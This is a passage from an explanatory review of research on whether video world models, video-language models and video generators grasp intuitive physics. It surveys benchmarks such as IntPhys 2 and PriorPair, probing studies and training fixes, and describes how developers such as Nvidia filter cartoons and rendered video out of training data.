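| VideoMAEv2 | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 56% |
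| People | – | 96% |

Each model's score on IntPhys 2 is its best from about a dozen runs with different settings. On a separate set of videos that allowed only one run, V-JEPA 2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored about 56%, while people scored 92%.

V-JEPA thus lost 44 points between two rendered tests, the second of which looks more like live footage. This is hard to explain by the look of the videos. More detailed results make some other explanations unlikely too:

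- **Moving cameras:** Bordes and colleagues found that the predictive models were also close to chance when the camera stood still.
- **Complicated backgrounds:** In the same study, V-JEPA 2 scored 54% on the easiest videos, which show colourful shapes in simple surroundings, and 59% on the hardest. Gemini 2.5 Flash did do better on the easy ones, with 64%.
- **Hidden objects as such:** In the earlier tests by Garrido and colleagues, V-JEPA was almost perfect on IntPhys pairs in which the event took place behind an obstacle.

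Limited memory is a more likely explanation, and Bordes and colleagues suggest it too. Objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2 than in the earlier tests, and the models can handle only a limited number of frames. If memory is the problem, a filmed version of the same events would probably be just as hard. Testing this would require filming and rendering matching scenes, as *PhysicsMind* did for balance.

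The video-language models were told in their prompts that the video came from a simulator and that they should judge the events and ignore the quality of the simulation. So they can't have failed merely because they mistook a rendered scene for poor live footage. People got less help, watching ten videos of possible events to get used to the style, and then did almost perfectly.

#### Information that the scores miss

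A model may contain information about whether an event is possible without using it in its answers or predictions. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier they train on the model's internal activity as it processes videos labelled possible or impossible.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, found a good deal of physical knowledge in video generators. Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, a probe on the generator WAN classified 81% of single videos correctly, compared with 71% for one on a version of V-JEPA 2. On IntPhys 2, accuracy fell to roughly 55–68% for every model they tested. The WAN result and Cosmos's 85% on IntPhys weaken the case that a model has to predict abstract representations to learn any physics.

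More elaborate probes are better at telling possible videos from impossible ones. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) used a probe that could follow changes over time. They grouped the IntPhys 2 videos in fours, two possible and two impossible, and counted a group as correct only if both possible videos scored as more plausible than both impossible ones. Random scores would achieve this one time in six. The probe succeeded in 74% of groups with VideoMAE, a pixel predictor, and in 66% with V-JEPA 2, although the V-JEPA 2 figure varied a lot between runs.

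The same kind of probe reached 95% with V-JEPA on pairs of more natural videos from another benchmark, where guessing would give 25%. The events and the scoring also differ between the benchmarks, so this result alone doesn't show that natural videos are easier for these models.

These probes learned from labelled examples of the test they were then scored on, whereas V-JEPA's surprise score involved no such training. The probes show that the models retain some relevant information, so the models may fail on IntPhys 2 partly because of how they use it.

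### What raises the surprise score

A high surprise score may have little to do with physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this with a rendered ball that falls towards either a solid platform or an opening. It then stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling, which gives four cases:

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
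|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Opening | Impossible | Possible |

If a model has learned that solid things hold a ball up, its surprise should be higher for the fall in the first row and for the stop in the second. V-JEPA 2's surprise was higher on average for the stop in both rows. Across 256 variations of the scene, its surprise depended on how the ball moved, regardless of whether anything was there to stop it.

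Hristov and colleagues also tried to classify videos as impossible when their score exceeded a threshold, which they chose using separate videos. This method misclassified about 69% of the possible videos as impossible, including every one in which the ball landed on the platform as it should.

Other changes unrelated to physical laws also affected the score. In rendered videos from a different collection, shifting all the colours throughout a clip slightly lowered the surprise score of a smaller V-JEPA 2 model. Freezing the video on a single frame usually raised it, although a still picture ought to be easy to predict. In that experiment, the encoder processed the entire clip before the model made its prediction, so the result may not apply when a model predicts what comes next from earlier frames alone.

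A jump in surprise when the ball hangs in midair would therefore be weak evidence that the model has learned about gravity, because its surprise might jump just as much when a ball lands on a shelf.

This objection only slightly weakens the 98% result on IntPhys. IntPhys also groups its videos in fours, so that a movement that is possible in one setting is impossible in another. A model that always found the same movement more surprising would score 50%. Hristov and colleagues' scene also depends on solidity, which was already one of V-JEPA's weak points on GRASP.

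GRASP is more exposed to this problem because its makers designed it for judging videos one at a time, and Garrido and colleagues found that even untrained networks could exploit accidental differences between its possible and impossible videos. The smaller V-JEPA scored 98% on GRASP's test of whether unsupported objects fall, but some of that score may come from the way the objects move, as it did with the ball over the opening.

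### Training on what a child sees

Perhaps the models have had the wrong kind of video. Infants show some grasp of object permanence before their first birthday, and they learn from a world that looks quite different from online tutorials. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, an opinion paper with an experiment, trained a V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They then compared it with other models on IntPhys 2:

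| Model | Training video | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| VideoMAE | The same children's video | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and type of video may not be enough. They suggest adding information about the child's own movements and actions, since children may learn physics partly by connecting what they do with what they see. Their suggestion fits the sceptics' argument that watching is passive.

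The experiment gives this conclusion only limited support, because all four models are so close to chance that their scores hardly differ. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 3,000 times as much video as the child-trained model and scored two points higher. The model trained on 128 hours of tutorials had scored above 70% on every IntPhys property, so IntPhys would have been a better test for finding a difference. Su and colleagues acknowledge that 472 hours is far less than a child sees, and that the cameras captured only part of the children's experience.

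Even if the child-trained model had done well, it would have learned only what real rooms look like from a child's height. IntPhys 2 would then have tested whether this knowledge carries over to scenes rendered in a game engine. Infants in the original looking experiments didn't have to make that transfer, because they were shown real objects.

### Looking for physics inside the models

A model that used the same physics for all video might work a bit like a video game, which stores each object's position, speed and direction and uses those same values for everything that happens to it. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2.

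These models process a video in a sequence of layers. The researchers trained a probe on each layer to tell possible from impossible IntPhys videos. In V-JEPA 2, the probes performed near chance in the early layers, then improved abruptly to about 85–95% accuracy roughly a third of the way through. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the end. In simple rendered videos of a single moving ball, the ball's speed could be read from the first layers, but its direction could be read only from the depth at which the probes became able to tell possible from impossible videos.

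Joseph and colleagues tested whether the model works out a movement's direction and then uses it to judge whether the movement is possible. They compared the patterns of internal activity that carry the two kinds of information. The average angle between the patterns was 69°, where 0° would mean they were the same and 90° would mean they had nothing in common. Only 7–13% of the pattern for possibility overlapped with the one for direction. The researchers conclude that the models have no compact store of physical facts that serves every task.

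The two abilities do rely on some of the same parts of V-JEPA 2. Suppressing the parts that compare neighbouring moments in the video lowered the model's accuracy on IntPhys from 78% to 52% and also made direction harder to read. The model's ability to recognise objects in still photographs dropped only slightly.

So even within rendered video, these models don't seem to have a single physics engine. But a model without one could still apply the same expectations to every kind of video. A person, for example, can expect dropped things to fall both in a kitchen and in a computer game without calculating their speed. V-JEPA's results on IntPhys and on object permanence in InfLevel-lab suggest that it applies some expectations to both rendered and filmed scenes.

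Hristov and colleagues tested how V-JEPA 2 separates the look of a video from its content by changing the colours of IntPhys 2 videos. In the first layer they measured, a colour shift moved the representation by 57% of the typical distance between two unrelated videos. By the last layer, this fell to 8%. But a simple classifier on an intermediate layer could tell which of four versions of a video it was given (the original, a darker one or one of two recoloured ones) 98% of the time. The same kind of classifier told possible from impossible events only 58% of the time.

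The model therefore gives less weight to colour in its later layers but still represents it. This does not show that it treats the difference between rendered and filmed video the same way, because the recoloured videos are still rendered. A more direct test would be to train a probe to recognise impossible events in rendered videos and then apply it, unchanged, to filmed ones. If the probe still worked, the model would be representing impossibility in much the same way in both.

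## Video-language models that explain away impossible events

On IntPhys 2, one video-language model rated most events plausible whatever the video showed. Researchers can't tell why from its yes-or-no answers. When they also ask such models to describe and explain a clip, the models often report an ordinary event that isn't in it.

*From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two clips in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, ignored a visible gap between a ball and a row of dominoes. In the first clip, which is physically impossible, the dominoes fall although the ball never touches them. GPT-4o explained that the ball had transferred kinetic energy to the dominoes. In the second, which is merely unexpected, the ball rolls past and the dominoes stay standing, but the model's answer still followed the familiar pattern of a ball knocking dominoes over.

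Zhao and colleagues conclude that expectations override visual evidence in these models. This is the same error as answering that the hanging ball fell. They built the PriorPair benchmark to measure how often it happens.

### How PriorPair works

PriorPair contains 828 pairs of clips, with each clip lasting about four seconds. Each pair has an ordinary clip and an altered clip of a very similar scene. The researchers used 660 pairs for training and kept 168 for testing.

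In 127 of the test pairs, the altered clip shows something impossible, such as a dog turning into a sheep, a campfire burning underwater, or a ball disappearing while a basket covers it. The model has to judge whether each video is physically valid. In the other 41 pairs, both clips are possible, but an expected event happens in only one. For example, a ball hits the dominoes in one clip and misses them in the other, or a hammer breaks the glass in one and only taps it in the other. For these pairs, the model has to judge whether the event occurred.

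The researchers built the pairs in four steps:

1. Experts chose an ordinary clip and trimmed it to a single physical interaction.
2. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro described what was visible. The experts corrected the description and removed any physical explanations, such as "due to gravity".
3. The team made the altered clip, either by editing the original (reordering it, playing it backwards or removing an object) or by having a video generator produce a new version with a different event.
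4. Three experts checked every pair, including for accidental clues.

Matching the clips matters because a model that relies only on expectation gives the same answer to both. Each clip shows a ball rolling towards dominoes, so the model reports a collision both times and is right once. It scores 50% if the clips are counted separately, but 0% on paired accuracy, which requires the right answer for both. Tossing a coin for each clip would give a paired accuracy of 25%.

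Zhao and colleagues also measure how lopsided a model's answers are:

bias = 100 × |Acc_pos − Acc_neg| / (Acc_pos + Acc_neg)

Acc_pos is the accuracy on the ordinary clips, and Acc_neg is the accuracy on the altered ones. A model with 90% accuracy on ordinary clips and 40% on altered ones has a bias of 100 × 50 / 130, or 38.5. Its average accuracy is 65%, but its paired accuracy must be between 30% and 40%, depending on how often it gets both clips in a pair wrong.

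A bias of 0 means the model does equally well on both kinds of clip, and 100 means it is right about only one kind. Guessing by coin toss would also give a bias of about 0, so a low bias indicates skill only when accuracy is also high.

### Most models do worse than a coin toss

The following scores date from September 2026, but the models are from 2024 and 2025. The columns for impossible and unexpected events combine results from PriorPair's eight categories.

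| Model | Impossible events | Unexpected events | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 32% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17% | 39% | 22% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 4% | 44% | 14% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 6% | 37% | 13% |

Five older open models scored between 2% and 11%. A score far below 25% suggests a strong tendency to give both clips the same answer. InternVL2.5's separate accuracies confirm this, at about 99% on the ordinary clips and 13% on the altered ones, with a bias of 77. VideoLLaMA3's figures were 98% and 15%, with a bias of 74.

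GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 0% on the nine test pairs in which objects vanish or appear. Random guessing would also fail all nine about one time in 13, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. By contrast, GPT-4o got eight of ten pairs right when something changed its identity. This may be because a dog that has become a sheep is still visible after the change, while a ball that has vanished is not.

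### Where the error arises

A model might explain away an impossible event because it lacks the necessary knowledge of physics, can't detect the relevant detail, or fails to use what it detects. Zhao and colleagues ran two pilot studies with VideoLLaMA3 to test these possibilities.

In one pilot, the model was trained on questions and answers about physics. Its false explanations became more elaborate, and it began using correct physical concepts to describe a collision that never took place. In the other pilot, the model was shown a single frame and asked where things were, and it correctly reported the gap between the ball and the dominoes.

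So the model had the physics knowledge it needed and could detect the gap. The error seems to arise when the model turns a series of frames into an account of what happened. However, the pilots are only illustrations, and a question about positions draws more attention to the gap than a question about the whole event does.

A larger analysis supports a similar conclusion. The researchers had InternVL2.5 describe all 168 altered test clips before judging them, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check whether each description contained the decisive fact.

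| | Impossible clips | Unexpected clips |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | 127 | 41 |
| Decisive fact in the description | 9 | 15 |
| Wrong judgement despite a correct description | 6 | 1 |

In the great majority of failures, the model's description of the clip was already wrong, usually because it left out the impossible event. The model "explained away" the event in only six clips, in the strict sense of describing it correctly and then calling it possible.

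In *When Perception Collides with Priors*, Tong, Cui and colleagues (2026) used the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 to make 984 clips that begin and end normally but show something impossible in the middle, such as a banana turning into a phone. The video-language model InternVL3.5 had to choose what happened from four options. It correctly picked the impossible event for 29% of the clips, hardly better than guessing. When it received a detailed written description instead of the clip, it was right 99% of the time.

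The model probably gets only weak evidence from the video and fills in the rest from experience. Its expectations are unlikely to be simply too strong, because then they should have overridden the written description as well. An ideal reasoner would do something similar with weak evidence. A person who watches through fog as a ball rolls towards some dominoes, and then sees the dominoes fall, will also report a collision.

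However, the written descriptions already identified the event that mattered, which the model would otherwise have had to do itself. The difficulty could therefore lie in seeing the event, connecting one frame with the next, or recognizing that this is the detail worth reporting.

Models don't always choose the plausible event over the one in the video. LLaVA-Video, another open model, picked the impossible event 73% of the time. But when Tong and colleagues told it to ignore the video and answer from common sense, it gave the common-sense answer for only 28% of the clips. It seems to have had trouble ignoring the video.

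### Watermelons, cookies and other tests

In a clip made by Sora, a watermelon explodes when shot and then becomes whole again. *VideoHallu* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL about the clip, and none detected that the melon had reassembled. They answered as if it had broken, as a shot watermelon normally would. Asked to explain what was odd about such a scene, Qwen2.5-VL suggested that the bullet had missed or that the gun was a toy.

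VideoHallu has 987 clips from seven video generators and 2,433 test questions. Of about 20 models tested in 2025, Qwen2.5-VL-32B did best, with 51% of its answers correct, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 50% and GPT-4o with 46%. The questions came from experts looking for content that models get wrong, so these scores don't show how often models fail on generated video in general. Many questions also concern simpler things, such as the number of objects in the scene, and the test has no matched ordinary clips for comparison. The results show that the watermelon error is easy to provoke, but expectation may not have caused every wrong answer.

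Models that reason step by step didn't do better. Li and colleagues tested several models that other teams had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by training it to reason about video. All scored below the original model's 51%, some only slightly. In the test with the banana, instructing InternVL3.5 to reason step by step lowered its score for spotting the impossible event from 29% to 13%. Extra reasoning may make a model more likely to conclude that the ordinary version of the event happened.

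#### A test that models could partly pass without watching

The models did much better on IPV-Bench, which Bai, Ci and Shou built from 902 generated clips for *Impossible Videos* (2025). Some clips break physical laws, as when a half-eaten cookie grows back, and others break biological, geographical or social rules, as when it snows in Singapore. The model chooses the best description of the impossible event from five options. LLaVA-NeXT scored 86%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 84% and GPT-4o 80%, while people scored 94% on a sample of the questions.

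A later test showed that some of this success didn't depend on the videos. In *TRAVL*, Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the physics questions from IPV-Bench without the clips. It still answered 51% correctly, compared with the 77% it had scored with the clips and the 20% expected from guessing. Four of the five options describe something impossible, and the wording of the question encourages the model to pick one of them.

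Bai and colleagues also asked the models to name the impossible event without giving them options. GPT-4o's answers scored 49% for how well they matched the correct explanation, compared with 83% for people. GPT-4o also did the grading, and when Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded instead, the score was 45%. GPT-4o's scores in the four categories were all 58% or higher, so the overall figure must come from a different calculation, but GPT-4o was well behind people either way.

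To avoid the wording problem, Motamed and colleagues built ImplausiBench from 150 filmed clips and 150 generated ones. Each generated clip starts from the same frame as a filmed one, then breaks the laws of physics. The models had to say whether the events were physically possible and explain why, and people judged their answers. The bias column shows PriorPair's measure, calculated from these 2025 scores.

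| Model | Filmed clips | Implausible clips | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 41% | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 33% | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97% | 19% | 68 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 99% | 3% | 94 |

A model that labels every clip plausible will score very well on filmed clips, and a tendency toward that answer partly explains Gemini's perfect score. But Gemini also did best on the implausible clips, so it was also better at telling the two apart.

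#### Video generators also return to the ordinary event

Video generators make a related mistake when a prompt asks for something impossible. Bai and colleagues gave ten generators 260 such prompts, including one in which someone pours water into a half-filled glass and the level stays the same. Annotators judged whether each clip looked good and whether it showed the impossible event.

OpenAI's Sora produced good-looking clips 98% of the time but showed the impossible event in only 26% of them. Mochi 1 did best on both counts together, with 37%. Many failed clips contained all the right objects but showed a normal scene. These scores are from March 2025, and current generators may follow such prompts better.

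But the pattern hasn't disappeared. *SciWorldBench* (November 2026), a benchmark of scientific experiments, pairs prompts that differ in one experimental condition and should produce different results. Video generators tended to show the same familiar result for both. Even when the prompt stated the correct result, the best of six open-weight models scored only 33%, whereas a written description was enough for InternVL3.5 to report the banana correctly.

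### Whether something else explains the failures

Most of the impossible clips in these tests come from video generators, which leave flaws such as flicker or melting edges. If those flaws obscure the event, the video-language models may be failing because the video is poor rather than because the event is impossible.

Some PriorPair clips can help answer this because the researchers made them by reordering existing footage instead of using a generator. In some, a person's steps are in the wrong order, and in others, a cup shatters before anyone throws it. The models still did badly on these 34 pairs. GPT-4o got 6 right, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 8, and InternVL2.5 and VideoLLaMA3 got none.

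However, edited films are full of jumps like the ones in these reordered clips, and experienced viewers hardly notice them. A walker may suddenly be further along the path because of a cut, and a broken cup may be whole again because the scene is a flashback. A model that has learned from edited video therefore has some reason to call these clips valid. The clips make it unlikely that generator flaws explain all the failures, but they are weak evidence that the models can't recognise impossible events.

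*PhyDetEx* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) tests models on 250 implausible clips, all generated, and 250 plausible ones, of which 102 are also generated. A model that rejected every clip that looked generated would get at most 59% of the plausible clips right. Qwen3-VL-30B got 90% of them right, so it wasn't simply reacting to the look of the clips. But it got only 58% of the implausible clips right, missing many violations that human annotators had seen and described.

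#### Too few frames

Video-language models usually receive only some of a video's frames, so they can miss a brief event that happens between two of them. Nearly all the models in PriorPair received 16 frames per clip, or about four per second. That should be enough to show that dominoes are still standing, but it could miss a very short touch.

Changes over time seem to be harder for models. On the multiple-choice questions in IPV-Bench, GPT-4o scored 91% when the scene itself looked impossible and 76% when it had to compare different moments.

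Yet models also struggle with still images, where there are no frames to miss. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026) used pairs of images showing a room from two viewpoints. In one image of each pair, they replaced an object with a view of it from the wrong angle. People identified the object in 85% of 615 pairs, while guessing would give 8%. OpenAI's GPT-5 identified it in 34% at its lowest reasoning setting and 30% at its highest.

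This test is about geometry and depends little on familiar events, but its results fit the idea that models get weak evidence from comparing images. That would make them rely more on expectation when they interpret a video. Sparse frames probably make the problem worse but are unlikely to be the whole cause.

#### The wording of the question

Wang and colleagues tested how the wording of a question affects models' answers about IPV-Bench's physics clips and a set of real clips. They asked whether the motion in each video "adheres to the real world". In some runs they added that the video might be AI-generated, and in others that it was AI-generated.

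| Model and hint | Implausible clips | Real clips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B, no hint | 65% | 78% | 72% |
| InternVL2.5-26B, "may be generated" | 82% | 60% | 71% |
| InternVL2.5-26B, "is generated" | 90% | 52% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, no hint | 51% | 88% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, "may be generated" | 50% | 89% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, "is generated" | 56% | 87% | 72% |

With InternVL, the wording greatly increased the number of implausible clips it caught, but accuracy fell by almost exactly as much on the real clips, for which the strongest hint was false. The hint made the model more likely to call a clip implausible without making it any better at telling the two kinds apart. The wording had little effect on the larger Qwen model.

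Wang and colleagues are more hopeful, concluding that the models have a latent understanding of physics but tend not to use it when they assume a video is real. There is some support for this. InternVL's explanations of what was wrong improved from 2.9 to 3.8 out of 5 with the hints, and a smaller version of the model got better at telling the clips apart when told that a clip might be generated.

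The prompt's wording can therefore explain a low score on a test that uses only impossible clips. It can't so easily explain low paired accuracy, because a model that labels more clips impossible will get more of the impossible ones right but may also mislabel the possible clips they are paired with.

### Training models to notice

Zhao and colleagues used their 660 training pairs to teach VideoLLaMA3 and InternVL2.5 to describe what is visible, then explain it, and only then give a judgement. They used both clips of a pair in the same training step to make the difference between them stand out. Training took three to six hours on four graphics cards.

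Paired accuracy rose from 13.7% to 41.7% for VideoLLaMA3 and from 13.1% to 45.8% for InternVL2.5. Their scores on a general test of video understanding hardly changed. Training on the same clips with only the final judgements raised InternVL2.5's paired accuracy to 29%, so about half of its gain came from exposure to this kind of video.

The models also became somewhat worse at ordinary clips, with VideoLLaMA3's accuracy falling from 98% to 85% and InternVL2.5's from 99% to 92%. Both were still right only about half the time on the altered clips.

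The results on IntPhys 2 are more worrying. Before training, InternVL2.5 judged 93% of the possible videos and 7% of the impossible ones correctly. After training, it judged 45% and 57% correctly. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that the improvement carries over to other tests, because the model had largely lost its bias toward calling videos possible. But its overall accuracy was 51%, and VideoLLaMA3's was 52%, which is about what random guessing would produce.

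The choice of training pairs also matters. InternVL2.5 got 37% of the unexpected pairs right before any training. After training on impossible events alone, it got 29%, which suggests that it had learned to judge events impossible more readily, not to interpret the video better. Training on unexpected events alone raised that score to 63% but lowered the one for impossible events from 6% to 2%. Only training on both kinds improved both scores.

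Other attempts have had similar trouble. TRAVL, a training method from Motamed and colleagues' paper of the same name, adds a component that follows objects from frame to frame. After this training, LLaVA-NeXT correctly explained 53% of the implausible clips in ImplausiBench, up from 3%, but its score on filmed clips dropped from 99% to 47%. When it only had to label clips as plausible or implausible, its average over the two kinds rose from 54% to 71%, so it had learned something. But all the implausible clips in that test are generated and all the plausible ones are filmed, so part of what it learned may be how generated video looks.

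PhyDetEx is the most encouraging of the three. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,588 pairs of real and generated clips. On their own test set, the model's accuracy rose from 57% to 76% on implausible clips and from 86% to 89% on plausible ones. The plausible clips included 102 generated ones, so the model can't have achieved this by rejecting everything generated. The test clips also came from different generators than the training clips. This suggests that a model can learn to detect more violations without flagging everything as implausible, at least when the violations are the kind that generators commonly produce.

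### Results from newer models

Tong and colleagues' November 2026 test provides the most direct comparison between model generations. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the impossible event in 74% of the clips, and its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, did so in 88%. But when the models had to ignore the video and answer from common sense, Gemini 3 Flash scored 82%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers had removed every clip that people got wrong, so people scored 100% on everything.

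*C³PO* (2026), a benchmark from August, tests what models do when video, sound and text contradict one another. It includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is more recent than Gemini 3 Flash (2025). *C³PO* found a large gap between people and the leading models, which often followed the text or the sound and ignored the picture. Gemini helped generate the test material, which may have given it an advantage.

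There are also signs of progress. *Physis-Lang* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to grade the physical realism of generated videos, replacing the grader that came with one benchmark. The original grader gave two generators almost the same score, 23.0 and 23.5, while GPT-5.5 gave them 49.4 and 57.0. The paper reports that GPT-5.5's ratings agreed with human judgement in most cases, which would be unlikely if the model explained away every violation.

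Paired-test scores do not seem to be available yet for models released in the second half of 2026. The models with published PriorPair scores are one to two years old, so the best current models would probably score higher than the 31% and 33% reported for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

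## A developer that removes cartoons from its training video

When a model describes a ball knocking over dominoes it never touched, the model is relying on what dominoes usually did in its training data. Some developers try to keep unrealistic motion out of that data. Nvidia did this for Cosmos-Predict2.5, a video generator meant to serve as a world model for robots and self-driving cars. Developers can also train robots on its output. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes how Nvidia selected the training video and why it left out cartoons.

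### From 35 million hours to 200 million clips

Nvidia started with more than 200 million videos, about 35 million hours, from proprietary collections and the internet. Software split them at every cut, trimmed black borders and discarded clips shorter than five seconds, which left over 6 billion clips. Filtering and removing near-duplicates reduced these to about 200 million clips. Nvidia says it kept about 4% of clips, compared with 30% for the previous Cosmos model.

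The splitting removes almost all cuts from the training video, so the model has even less exposure to film editing than the first-time viewers in Turkey. This hardly matters for a robot, because its camera never cuts to another scene.

Several filters check for picture-quality problems such as distortion or noise. Others target things that are in the picture but not in the scene. For example, a text detector rejects clips with a lot of overlaid text. A subtitle stays in the same place on the screen when the camera turns, and nobody in the scene can walk in front of it, so a model that mistook subtitles for objects would learn incorrect geometry.

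Another filter looks for video within video and for poor transitions. A clip with a smaller video set into it has the same problem as the filmed television. In a slow dissolve, a kitchen may turn into a beach, which would mislead a model that treated the change as something that happened to the kitchen.

A video-language model then checks the remaining clips for other unwanted features. Nvidia runs this filter last because it needs the most computation. The model comes from the Qwen2.5-VL family, and a model from that family did badly on the implausible clips in ImplausiBench, so this check probably misses many photorealistic clips in which something impossible happens.

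Finally, a classifier sorts the clips by content into 26 types. At this stage Nvidia excludes video games, synthetic patterns, animations and cartoons. It describes them as physically unrealistic and says it removes them "to maintain alignment with the physical world distributions".

Nvidia's rule filters videos by medium, though the reason for it is physics. It removes racing games, which may compute collisions quite carefully, but could easily keep a live-action film that shows an actor flying on hidden wires. Nvidia also sped up some robot videos in which the robot moved too slowly, so anything the robot dropped would fall faster than it should.

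Nvidia doesn't report the classifier's error rate or how many clips each filter removed. The company's use of the classifier on such a large collection still suggests that software can sort video by medium well enough to be useful. But the world model is a separate system, and it doesn't learn to recognise cartoons just because the classifier can.

### Where other developers draw the line

*PAN* (2025) describes a world model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence that predicts the results of actions stated in words. Its developers removed 83.9% of their clips. Their last filter, trained on clips labelled by people, rejects screen recordings because they "lack real-world dynamics". It also rejects heavily edited clips with transitions, animations or special effects.

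These categories were small. Only about a quarter of the original clips reached the last filter, which flagged 6.0% of those that did as heavily edited and 1.4% as screen recordings. The clips it flagged as heavily edited made up about 1.6% of the original set. Many more clips failed because they contained a cut or showed someone talking to the camera.

*Kairos* (2026), which describes a world model for robots, expresses more concern about generated video. Its developers trained a detector for such video and exclude the clips it flags from some stages of training, because poorly generated clips can contain "misleading physical patterns". They might use generated clips later in training if they can validate them. They also exclude text-heavy clips early on, but may bring some back if the model needs to handle text or screen interfaces.

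Nvidia now keeps clips with overlaid text in the first stage of training but still rejects split-screen clips, according to *Cosmos 3* (2026), which describes the successor to Cosmos-Predict2.5. The paper doesn't list cartoons as a reason for rejecting clips, although Nvidia sorts the clips into 47 categories and could use those to exclude cartoons. In a later stage, Nvidia adds rendered video from its own simulators.

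Developers who want their models to produce animation collect it on purpose. *Vidu S2* (2026) reports a particular effort to gather 2D and 3D animation. *Hunyuan-Game* (2025), which generates material for games, trained a model to label clips as 2D or 3D and used the labels to balance the two. Its developers filtered strictly because most of their raw material was 2D animation, which often hardly moves.

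### Rendered video that improved a generator

A blanket rule against artificial video would also exclude material that can help. In *Synthetic Video Enhances Physical Fidelity in Video Synthesis* (2025), Zhao, Ni and colleagues further trained a generator that had learned from more than 200 million real videos, using a mixture of real and rendered ones. The rendered videos included 32,847 clips of still objects with a moving camera and 18,364 clips of people making various movements in simple rooms.

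Annotators then judged videos generated from ten prompts for each task. A video succeeded if it followed the prompt without visible faults, such as collapsing limbs:

| Task | Before | After | OpenAI's Sora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnastics | 9% | 61% | 15% |
| Dancing | 30% | 86% | 44% |
| Camera circling a subject | 20% | 80% | 25% |
| Subject on a plain background | 26% | 84% | 4% |

These gains are large, even for a small set of prompts. But the comparison is with the same model before the extra training, and filmed clips of dancing might also have helped. The test also covers only part of physics. It checks whether bodies keep their shape and whether objects look right from every side, not whether dropped things fall correctly. The researchers say the model still doesn't understand the underlying physics.

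When the captions of the rendered clips included a tag such as "animated" or "rendered", 90% of the dance videos succeeded, compared with 12.5% without the tags. Without them, the model also produced animated characters or collapsing bodies more often. This fits the mixture formula, because a tag identifies which source a clip comes from, so the model can learn the movements from rendered clips without copying their look. The tags worked much better than the notices that Slocum and colleagues put on false documents, perhaps because it is easier to separate a movement from a visual style than to read a plausible claim without absorbing it.

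The quality of the rendering also mattered. Lower-quality rendering reduced the success rate for gymnastics from 83% to 42%, and cruder 3D objects reduced the rate for circling shots from 85% to 23%. Adding more rendered video didn't always help. When it made up half of the training mixture, success rose to 85% after 10,000 steps but fell to 80% after 15,000, and some videos began to fail because they looked rendered.

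To reduce this effect, the researchers trained a second model to reproduce only the rendered look, and used it to steer the generator away from that look. Evaluators preferred the result in 39% of comparisons and found it worse in 8%.

### Why simulated graphics and cartoons may have opposite effects

Graphics software computes every frame of a rendered video from the same 3D scene, so a chair keeps its proportions as the camera circles it, and its hidden side looks the same each time it comes into view. If a physics engine moves the objects, they also fall and collide according to consistent rules. Cartoon artists, by contrast, can stretch a character, leave it hanging in the air or hold one pose for half a second. Most of the regularities in simulated clips therefore also hold in the real world, while many of those in cartoons don't.

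Rendering software will draw any motion that an animator specifies, so a 3D animated film can have correct perspective but unrealistic gravity. Filtering by how the motion was produced would make more sense than filtering by whether a computer drew the picture, but how the motion was produced is much harder to tell from the frames.

Even carefully simulated video doesn't always help much. For Cosmos 3, Nvidia made five collections of rendered video, including one from 76,489 simulations of dominoes, billiards, collapsing towers and similar scenes. It trained copies of the same model on each collection and on all five together, then scored the videos they generated:

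| Added video | Overall score | Physics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.67 | 94.58 |
| Physics simulations | 79.62 | 94.72 |
| Driving simulations | 79.76 | 94.58 |
| All five collections | 79.77 | – |

The driving simulations even lowered the driving score slightly, from 70.86 to 70.48. Differences this small may be due to chance. The physics score was already close to its maximum, so it had little room to improve, whereas the generator in the dancing study had been failing most of the time.

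*PhysAlign* (2026) reports a larger benefit. A generator trained on 3,000 synthetic clips did better on a physics measure than one trained on about ten times as much real video. But the training method also used exact information about geometry and physics that came with the synthetic clips, so the result can't be credited to the video alone.

### Whether anyone has measured the harm

None of these studies tests whether training on cartoons harms a world model, so the harm is a plausible assumption. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* doesn't report a comparison of the same model trained with and without cartoons, and no other published study seems to have made one.

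The best support for it comes from *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026), which estimates how much each training clip helps a generator produce a particular motion, such as rolling or floating. In simplified form, the estimate is

influence = g(target) · g(clip)

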